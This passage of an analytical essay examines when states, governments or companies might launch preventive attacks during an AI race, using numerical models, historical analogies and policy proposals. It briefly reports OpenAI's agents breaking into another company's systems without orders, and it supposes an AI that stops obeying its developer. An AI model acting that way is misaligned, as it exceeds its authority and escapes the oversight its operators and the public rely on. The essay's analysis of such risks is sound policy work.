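Suppose a rival would gain 10 units from an attack and lose 40 from American retaliation. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 25 percent. The rival would surely expect a higher chance than that after bombing Virginia, but it might expect a lower one after sabotaging a leased building in a small country that has no treaty with the United States.

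A company that spreads its computers across several countries makes its research harder to stop with one attack, but it also makes attacking each site less risky. Chips that the United States placed abroad to reassure its rivals would also be less risky to attack. A government could raise the risk to attackers by announcing in advance which foreign sites it would defend, but it would then have to be willing to fight for a company's property.

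### A government facing its own company

A government might also fear that a domestic company will soon be too strong to control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some writers think superintelligence could let even a non-state actor take over the world. If officials believed this, they would face a closing window of their own, because they could stop the company with a letter today but perhaps not in two years.

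The logic of preventive war is nevertheless much weaker here, because the government has little to lose by waiting as long as its legal tools keep working. Suppose restraining the company would do the government 5 units of harm, whether it acted now or next year, and an uncontrolled company would do it 100. By next year the government will know whether the company is dangerous, so if it waits, it can avoid the 5 units of harm if restraint proves unnecessary.

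| Chance that the company becomes dangerous | The government should wait if the chance that its tools still work next year is above |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0% (it should always wait) |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% |

A state that fears a foreign rival cannot count on such tools now or next year. It can stop the rival by force only by attacking, which may start a war.

The commitment problem is weaker too. A company can sign a contract that gives inspectors access to its laboratories. If it breaks the contract, a court can fine it and authorize the police to enter the building, but no court can do this to a state that breaks a treaty.

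At present the company has more reason to worry about broken promises than the government does. According to another Lawfare article, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the June order, which gave the government 30 days of access instead of the 90 in an earlier draft. Ten days after President Trump signed an order ruling out mandatory licences, his administration made Anthropic withdraw two models. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order instead relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

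A company that expects officials to seize its best models has a reason to hide how capable those models are, move computers abroad or finish its work sooner. Each would make the AI lead harder for everyone else, including rival states, to measure.

#### Taking over a company

A government could go further and seize the company, as American presidents have done in other industries in wartime. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 and kept them for just over two years. Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

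Railways kept running under new management because the tracks and most of the workers stayed. If the government seized an AI company, it would get the chips and models, but the researchers could resign. Many of them are foreign, and Rozenshtein points out that the June ban risked denying model access to some of the researchers needed to fix the models. A hostile takeover could therefore reduce the lead it was meant to secure.

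A government's seizure of an AI company could also alarm rivals, because it would be the clearest sign yet that a private lead had become state power. If China's leaders saw a seizure coming, they might think they had to act before that government finished integrating the company's AI into its armed forces.

#### When legal tools would stop working

Some of the government's tools could fail long before any company had superintelligence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and gets a reply. A court could rule that this is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it.

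Export controls also need physical chokepoints to work, R Street argues. The June letter worked because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled and because Anthropic obeyed. If the company had already published the models for download, withdrawing them would have achieved very little.

Dependence on a company's AI also weakens a government's position. When Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to national security, he gave the armed forces six months to stop using its products. If a government needs that long to replace a chatbot, it may find it impossible to switch off a system that runs its logistics and guards its networks. Officials would already know what a shutdown would do, so the company would not have to threaten one.

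The government also has to know what the companies' models can do. Under the June order, developers decide whether to ask the government to assess a model under development, and the assessment covers hacking ability. A model could greatly speed up AI research inside a company for months without the government assessing it.

Finally, courts rely on police to enforce their orders. A company with a decisive advantage could ignore the courts and break its earlier contracts, as a state can break a treaty. The AI itself could do the same if it stopped obeying the company. In either case, the government's best chance to act would be earlier, so it would have as strong an incentive to act before its window closed as a state facing a rising rival.

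#### What Anthropic's ownership changes

Most large companies answer to shareholders, who could press a reluctant management to accept a profitable government contract. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) describes a different arrangement at Anthropic, set out in the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

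No competitor, foreign fund or American government agency can buy control of Anthropic on the stock market. Shareholders cannot force it to drop its limits on military use or to train its next model sooner. This makes it easier for the company to hold back when doing so is expensive.

The structure does not protect Anthropic from the state. An export order or a court judgment binds the company no matter how its shareholders vote. Concentrated control may even make the company easier to pressure, since officials would need to persuade or threaten only a few people.

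The structure means that a foreign state must judge the intentions of another small group, and those intentions could change just as a government's could. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, and the company can amend the trust's powers. A Chinese leader who trusted the present founders still could not be sure who would be in charge when the promise had to be kept.

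### Company against company

Mueller mentions in a footnote that his analysis of preventive attacks could extend to AI companies attacking their commercial rivals. Companies would have a motive to attack if the first to build self-improving AI takes most of the market, because its competitors may then go out of business.

But a company that is falling behind has better options than sabotage. It can train on a stronger model's outputs, and it can hire the people who built the model, whereas a state can rarely hire away the officers of a rival's army. In 2025 Meta offered OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Destroying a competitor's data centre only weakens the competitor, while hiring its best researcher also strengthens the new employer and is legal.

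When companies think a competitor has wronged them, they go to court. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees to obtain trade secrets. Even after OpenAI's runaway agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face called the police and did not hack back.

The law makes an actual attack too risky to be worthwhile. Suppose crippling a competitor's research would be worth 10 units to a company, and its managers would lose 100 units through prison sentences and the collapse of the business if investigators caught them. The attack would be worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught were below 10 percent. Under the June executive order, the attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which should raise both the chance of getting caught and the penalty.

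This protection depends on the company expecting the law to still apply afterwards. If its managers thought there was an even chance that superintelligence would soon put them beyond the reach of any court, the threshold in the example would double to 20 percent. The protection also works best within one country. An American company is unlikely to get a Chinese court to punish a Chinese competitor, so disputes between the two companies tend to become disputes between their governments.

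A company can also benefit when its own government acts against a competitor. The partner that reported the weakness in Fable's safeguards was reportedly Amazon, which had little reason to harm Anthropic because it is a major investor in the company and supplies it with computing power. But the episode showed that one report to officials could get a product removed from the market within days. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could restrict one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. Lobbying for such a decision would be cheaper and much less risky than sabotage, and it is probably the closest American companies will come to a preventive attack on each other.

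### A company with an army

The English East India Company shows what can happen when a private company has fewer limits on its power. Founded in 1600 to trade with Asia, it acquired its own forts, warships and soldiers, and used them against foreign rulers and a competing company.

In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, ordered the company to stop strengthening its fortifications at Calcutta. It refused, and he captured the city. The attack was partly preventive, though he also had grievances over trade and a fugitive the company was sheltering. Royal Navy ships helped the company retake Calcutta, so he faced the British state as well as a private company. Within a year the company had defeated him and put another ruler in his place.

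From 1749 to 1754, the English company and its French competitor backed opposing local princes in a war in southern India, while Britain and France were officially at peace.

The British government gained control of the East India Company slowly. Parliament passed its first major law to regulate the company in 1773, when the company needed a loan. In 1784, it set up a government board to supervise the company. The Crown took over the company's territories in 1858, after a huge rebellion. Many members of Parliament had owned shares in the company they were responsible for regulating.

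The comparison fits best where a foreign ruler had to guess whether a state backed a company, but it fails on how much control the state had over the company. Letters from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, where the East India Company had armed men to carry out its decisions. By the early nineteenth century it had roughly 200,000 soldiers. Anthropic has no soldiers, and its offices, bank accounts and most of its staff are within reach of American police. It obeyed a letter within hours.

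Bengal's rulers could also see the East India Company building its walls. An AI company's equivalent would be a model running inside its own data centres, which would be harder for a government to see. The comparison would fit better if AI companies moved their main computers out of their government's reach, or built systems that could defend themselves against that government.

### Whether companies can promise restraint

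On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company would continue smaller-scale research. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

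The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 6 percent of the delay's length. One likely reason is that research continues during the pause, so the training run starts later but with better methods. Another is that the other companies do not stop.

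A foreign rival would care about the best American model, whoever built it. Suppose the leading American company is seven months ahead of China and the next American company is six months ahead. If the leader stopped for three months, the American lead would shrink by only one month.

The delay is still some evidence about Anthropic's intentions, because a company with nothing to gain from caution would be unlikely to give its competitors six weeks. But it is weak evidence about the future, because the same executives can end the pause whenever they like. Outsiders, who saw only a redacted version of METR's findings, also cannot easily check what happens during the pause.

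Companies could promise more if they all paused together. But competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to prevent companies from restricting supply. The government would probably have to approve a joint pause, and might have to sign the agreement itself.

### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel that would bring governments and companies into the same agreement. Its purpose would be to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, which is more modest than a pause because members would continue developing both.

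Vaynman and Volpe take encouragement from the Cold War. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. These choices had practical reasons, but they also made it easier to tell missiles from space rockets. Governments and companies could make similar choices about AI, such as running military systems on separate networks.

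They argue that no single state could impose such rules because AI has spread too widely. Even a deal between the United States and China would leave out companies that decide how people use the technology. A cartel could set one standard for its members and stricter terms for everyone else. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that began partly to keep commercial competition fair and later turned to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It kept India from buying sensitive technology until 2008.

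They give three reasons why companies might join, each with a precedent. The events of 2026 support some of these better than others.

| Reason to join | Precedent | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay more for approved products | Certified wood sells at higher prices, and big retailers insist on it. | Weak. Anthropic risked its Pentagon business to keep two limits on use. |
| Staying out costs more than joining | American chemical companies faced losing up to $600 million a year if excluded from markets under the Chemical Weapons Convention. | Strong. OpenAI limited its launch two weeks after Anthropic lost two models. |
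| Governments provide services that companies cannot | Customs agencies in 86 countries help to keep conflict diamonds off the market. | Plausible. Intelligence agencies could help companies detect theft. |

The first reason is weak partly because the companies have become so large. Bloomberg Government put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February. A contract worth up to $200 million is about 0.05 percent of that.

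In the dispute over Fable, a product for ordinary customers, officials said that a way around its safeguards could make a cyberweapon work. A watermark on military systems would not have helped, because the danger officials saw was in a civilian system. The watermark proposal is more promising for drones, missiles and other equipment that inspectors can examine than for the general-purpose models behind most fears of a decisive lead.

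Vaynman and Volpe accept that a cartel would work only if any advantage from cheating were small and short-lived, the first developer of AGI could not eliminate its adversaries, and the rules did not expose companies' secrets. Under roughly the same conditions, a rival would have little reason to attack anyway. If leaders came to believe that a decisive advantage was close, they would be more tempted both to strike and to cheat.

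Outsiders would also have little reason to accept a cartel's rules unless exclusion hurt them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had power over India because few countries made what India wanted. A cartel could not withhold a model that one of its own members had released for anyone to download, so exclusion would do little harm until Moonshot and the other Chinese companies that publish their best models stopped doing so.

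## Which situations bring the conditions together

An attack becomes likely only when several of the five conditions hold at once, whether a state or a company leads in AI. A government is unlikely to attack if it fears a rival's AI but has no way to stop it, or if it could stop it but sees no need to. Some conditions tend to occur together, while others tend to rule each other out.

### Conditions that work against each other

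A fast power shift gives a rival more to fear but less time to measure the shift. Suppose the rival's intelligence about the front-runner is always four months old. If the front-runner's AI doubles in ability every two years, the rival's estimate is about 11 percent too low. If it doubles every four months, the AI is twice as capable as the rival thinks. The rival's leaders might then learn of a decisive lead only after they had lost their chance to attack. Speed also helps the rival somewhat, because a sudden jump is easier to notice than a slow climb, even if analysts can't agree on what caused it.

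A front-runner close to a decisive advantage is more frightening but also harder to attack. The table extends an earlier example, in which the rival would suffer 100 units of harm if the front-runner gained a decisive lead and an expected 20 units if it attacked.

| Months from now | Chance that a decisive lead is coming, as the rival sees it | Chance that an attack would prevent it | Expected benefit of attacking |
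|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| 3 | 30% | 55% | 16.5 |
| 6 | 60% | 40% | 24 |
| 9 | 80% | 20% | 16 |
| 12 | 95% | 5% | 4.75 |

With these invented numbers, attacking is worthwhile only around the sixth month, when leaders take the threat seriously and still think they can stop it. If the front-runner's ability to retaliate raised the expected loss from attacking to 25, attacking would not be worthwhile in any month.

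Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a RAND study making a similar point about systems for finding nuclear missile launchers. A system that is "nearly effective might be even more dangerous than one that already works", because the owner of the launchers can still respond. But the owner could respond without attacking, as in the article's examples, where North Korea builds more launchers and Russia develops weapons that are harder to find.

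Secrecy hides the targets an attacker would need to hit, but it also leaves the rival guessing about what the front-runner has. Suppose the rival of an open front-runner sees a 10 percent chance that the front-runner will gain a decisive lead, and a 50 percent chance that an attack would prevent it. If secrecy raised the first figure to 25 percent and cut the second to 20 percent, the expected benefit of attacking would not change, because the product of the two figures is 5 percent in both cases. Secrecy therefore makes an attack more attractive only if it raises the perceived chance of a decisive lead by a larger factor than it lowers the attack's perceived chance of success. A front-runner could get most of the protection while causing less fear by hiding where it keeps its backups and showing outsiders what its models can do.

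### How much the connections matter

If each of the five conditions had a 50 percent chance of holding, and the conditions were independent, all five would hold together about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). The 50 percent figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured these chances.

A shared cause can raise the figure without making any single condition more likely overall. Suppose there is an even chance that leaders will come to believe that AGI is decisive. If they do, each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 20 percent chance. Each condition still holds half the time, but the chance that all five hold is now:

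0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ = 0.16, or 16 percent

The figure is lower when conditions conflict. In one case in the table, one condition holds 20 percent of the time when another holds, and 80 percent of the time when the other does not.

| How the conditions are connected | All five hold | At least four hold |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 3% | 19% |
| Two of them conflict | 1% | 15% |
| Two of them can never hold together | 0% | 12.5% |
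| One belief affects all five | 16% | 37% |
| All five always rise and fall together | 50% | 50% |

The last column matters because leaders sometimes act with a condition missing. Japan's leaders attacked in 1941 without much confidence that they would win. If four conditions can be enough, the chance of a dangerous combination in the independent case is about six times as high as when every condition is required. Even if two of the conditions can never hold together, that offers limited protection. These figures are not probabilities of war, because leaders can hold back even when every condition holds.

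There is some evidence that how large an advantage people expect from AGI affects several conditions. In the exercises run by Predd and colleagues, participants who expected AGI to give its first developer a lasting advantage also wanted a more aggressive response. Conversely, Weisiger argues that if policymakers doubt that AGI will bring decisive victories, they have less reason to keep their work secret or to rush it, and preventive conflict should be unlikely. Doubt would then make the expected power shift look smaller, slow the race and make it easier to follow.

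But believing in AGI does not make a data centre easier to destroy. If the chance that an attack would work stayed at 50 percent whatever leaders believed, and the other four conditions stayed correlated as before, all five would hold about 10 percent of the time instead of 16 percent.

Multiplying separate estimates for each condition understates the chance that all of them hold if the conditions share a cause, and overstates it if they conflict. When estimating whether China would sabotage American AI, Delaney handled this problem sensibly by asking how likely each step was if the earlier ones had already happened.

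### What Burdette and Demelash found

Burdette and Demelash ask how continued rapid progress towards AGI would affect international stability, and leave the technical forecasts to others. In their account, the risk of preventive war depends on a combination of four variables: the expected power shift, how well preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether conflict looks inevitable. Clark quotes them as saying that attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift that will leave it exposed to a hostile rival and believes that force is a cost-effective way to forestall its decline. A government that feared the shift but did not believe force was a cost-effective response would have no reason to attack.

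Burdette and Demelash then examine three scenarios in which the pressure to act preventively could lead to military action. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The first version of the paper makes this comparison for preventive war, while the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes it for preventive attacks, which need not lead to war.

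The finding compares two unlikely events. If an attack to prevent a monopoly had a 1 percent chance and an attack to preserve one had a 3 percent chance, the second would be three times as likely but still improbable.

### Why a monopolist might be more likely to attack

A monopolist knows that AGI works and has its own systems to plan an attack. It also faces an opponent that is weaker now than it will be later, and fighting a weak opponent usually brings smaller losses than fighting a strong one.

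The bargaining model shows how much this can matter. Suppose two states each expect their chance of winning a war to fall by 40 percentage points, one because it will lose a monopoly and the other because its rival will gain one.

The monopolist's chance of winning a war would fall from 90 to 50 percent once the follower caught up, and a war then would cost it 3. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5 − 3), or 2.8. War today is worth 9 minus its cost, so the monopolist attacks if that cost is below 6.2.

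The challenger's chance of winning would fall from 50 to 10 percent. If a later war would cost it at least 1, it would have nothing left to bargain with, so waiting is worth only 1. War today is worth 5 minus its cost, so the challenger attacks only if that cost is below 4. The cost would also probably be higher, because its opponent is its equal.

| State | Chance of winning now | Chance later | Highest acceptable cost of war |
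|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist about to lose its monopoly | 90% | 50% | 6.2 |
| Challenger about to face a monopolist | 50% | 10% | 4 |
| The same challenger, fearing a further loss of 10 | 50% | 10% | 13 |

The result reverses in the last row. A monopolist that loses its monopoly usually ends up facing an equal, while a challenger may end up at the mercy of its rival. Burdette and Demelash's finding therefore holds only if the monopolist's lower costs and better evidence outweigh the challenger's greater fear. If the opponent could respond with nuclear weapons, the cost of war would far exceed all three limits.

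America's nuclear monopoly is the closest historical test, and it counts somewhat against the finding. The United States knew that its weapon worked and that its opponent had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, yet it did not start a war to keep its monopoly. It had moral and military reasons for restraint, and it may also have thought it had more time. In 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. A state that expects its monopoly to last four more years has little reason to hurry, and it may not discover its mistake until the monopoly has ended.

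The test is weak because it is a single case. If monopolists attacked half the time, one that held back would not be surprising. An AI monopolist's position would also differ in two ways. It could try sabotage or a cyberattack, which might be a far smaller undertaking than the war American planners had to consider. But if the follower were China or the United States, it would already have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1948. The history is therefore a better guide to whether a monopolist would start a war than to whether it would try to sabotage a training run.

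### Other routes from AI to war

Preventive war is only one way AI could lead to fighting. Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak describe five others in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), which RAND summarises. AI could give a state new opportunities for aggression, or let it fight with smaller losses of life and equipment. It could cause so much economic and social upheaval that leaders look for an enemy abroad. Military AI could take actions nobody intended. AI systems could also give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

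The four researchers think none of these routes is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures limit the risk further.

Several of the routes could also help cause a preventive war. If wars take fewer lives and less money to fight, a government expects to lose less by attacking, and hawkish advice makes leaders more confident that an attack will work. An accident could make a rival look more hostile than it is. Even if each of these is unlikely to start a war alone, it could make a government that already fears a rival's lead more likely to attack.

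An incident since the article came out supports both its warnings and its reassurance. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company without orders from anyone, which shows that unintended attacks are no longer hypothetical and that human oversight can fail. The incident did not cause an international crisis, but the victim was also an American company.

### How fear of a lead could reach Taiwan

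RAND has also published a scenario in which most of the conditions come together. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe it as one of eight possible futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They reviewed existing research, drafted the scenarios, then tested and revised them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose the scenarios for their potential impact, not their probability, so including a war scenario is not evidence of how likely such a war is.

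In the "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario, China sees the growing American lead in AI as a military threat and fears falling behind permanently. Advances in American AI, changes in the structure of American forces and China's loss of access to advanced chips all add to this fear. Like Japan before Pearl Harbor, China worries about economic strangulation, and its leaders also fear losing control at home. They might then greatly increase their efforts to control Taiwan, including by threatening military action, and the conflict could escalate uncontrollably.

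In this account, American chip controls strengthen several of the conditions for preventive war at once. They reduce the harm that a war over Taiwan would do to China's AI industry, and they make the American lead look more lasting and American intentions more hostile.

The weakest part of the scenario is Pavel and colleagues' explicit assumption that controlling key points in the AI supply chain is enough to hold back a rival. If it isn't, they expect AGI to spread to many countries, which would bring different tensions but probably not this war. The pace of progress makes the assumption harder to satisfy, because the lead would have to grow quickly enough to frighten China's leaders but slowly enough for new chips to matter. Losing Taiwan's factories would hurt American AI mainly over several years, as existing chips became outdated, so in a fast race the United States might reach its goal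 with chips it already had. In a slow race, China might have time to catch up without a war.

Pavel and colleagues cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the Stuxnet operation as evidence that states will take significant military risks to stop a rival's technology. Both targets were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons, so these examples are weaker evidence for a war between China and the United States. Pavel and colleagues also recognise that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy. These could restrain its leaders, but perhaps not if they thought AGI would decide their country's long-term power.

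The same nuclear weapons could make a limited move look safer. Chinese leaders who would never attack a data centre in Virginia might still threaten Taiwan if they expected the United States to avoid a direct fight. AI would be among the causes of a war that began this way, even though nobody had ordered an attack on AI facilities.

### Three cases

CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close, one has it, and both have it. The conditions combine differently in the first three.

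| Condition | Near parity, slow progress | A lead of months, fast progress | A monopolist with a follower closing in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely attacker | Neither side has much reason | The state that is behind | The monopolist |
| A large and measurable power shift | No. Changes are small, and each side can adjust. | Possibly large, but hard to measure in time | Large. The monopolist knows what AGI can do, but may misjudge how close the follower is. |
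| An advantage from moving first | Little, because the victim has time to rebuild | Some, if a delay of months would let the attacker catch up | Some, but the monopolist may have to keep attacking |
| Confident leaders | Unlikely | Mixed. The evidence is poor, but leaders have little time to test their plans. | More likely, because AI can help plan the attack |
| Low expected costs | Only for minor sabotage | Only for sabotage and cyberattack | Lower if AI protects the attacker, though a nuclear-armed follower can still retaliate |
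| Expected hostility | About the same as today | High if the rival expects a decisive lead | Uncertain, because the follower may want only parity |
| Most likely use of force | Minor sabotage | Sabotage, or a crisis over Taiwan | Sabotage, or an ultimatum backed by a threat of force |

Near parity with slow progress is the safest of the three situations. Neither country has a large advantage to lose, and each can respond to the other's gains by investing more. Another dispute could still lead to war, but AI would add little to the reasons for it.

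Late 2026 looks most like the middle case. Chinese models are some months behind, and progress at the leading American companies has sped up sharply. Fear could grow quickly, but a rival would struggle to show that a decisive lead was coming, and an open strike on a nuclear-armed opponent would be extremely dangerous. The expected size of the shift and expected hostility are the two conditions most likely to change suddenly. A visible breakthrough during a confrontation over Taiwan could change both within days.

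The monopolist meets more of the conditions than anyone in the other two cases, but it might have little time to act. If China stayed seven months behind, an American monopoly on AGI would last seven months, compared with about four years for the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. A government that needed four months to recognise what it had and three more to prepare an attack would use up all seven. The situation Burdette and Demelash worry about most therefore requires a wider gap than today's, or a government that acts unusually fast.

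A series of short monopolies could add up to a longer one. By the time the follower has AGI, the front-runner might have something much more powerful and want to keep that to itself. But if AGI's arrival is hard to observe, the front-runner may not know it has a monopoly, in which case it is unlikely to start a war to keep it.

Both sides would have alternatives to an attack. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Either would help the follower far more than bombing the front-runner's data centres. A monopolist could demand that the follower stop and accept inspectors. This might succeed without violence, but a nuclear-armed follower could refuse, and the monopolist would then have to attack or back down.

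The middle case also becomes more dangerous if leaders expect the monopolist's case to follow. A Chinese official who accepted Burdette and Demelash's finding would expect China to be most exposed once the United States had AGI and China was about to get it. That would give China a reason to act earlier, while the United States still had no monopoly to defend. Mazarr's proposal that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes is meant to reduce this kind of fear.
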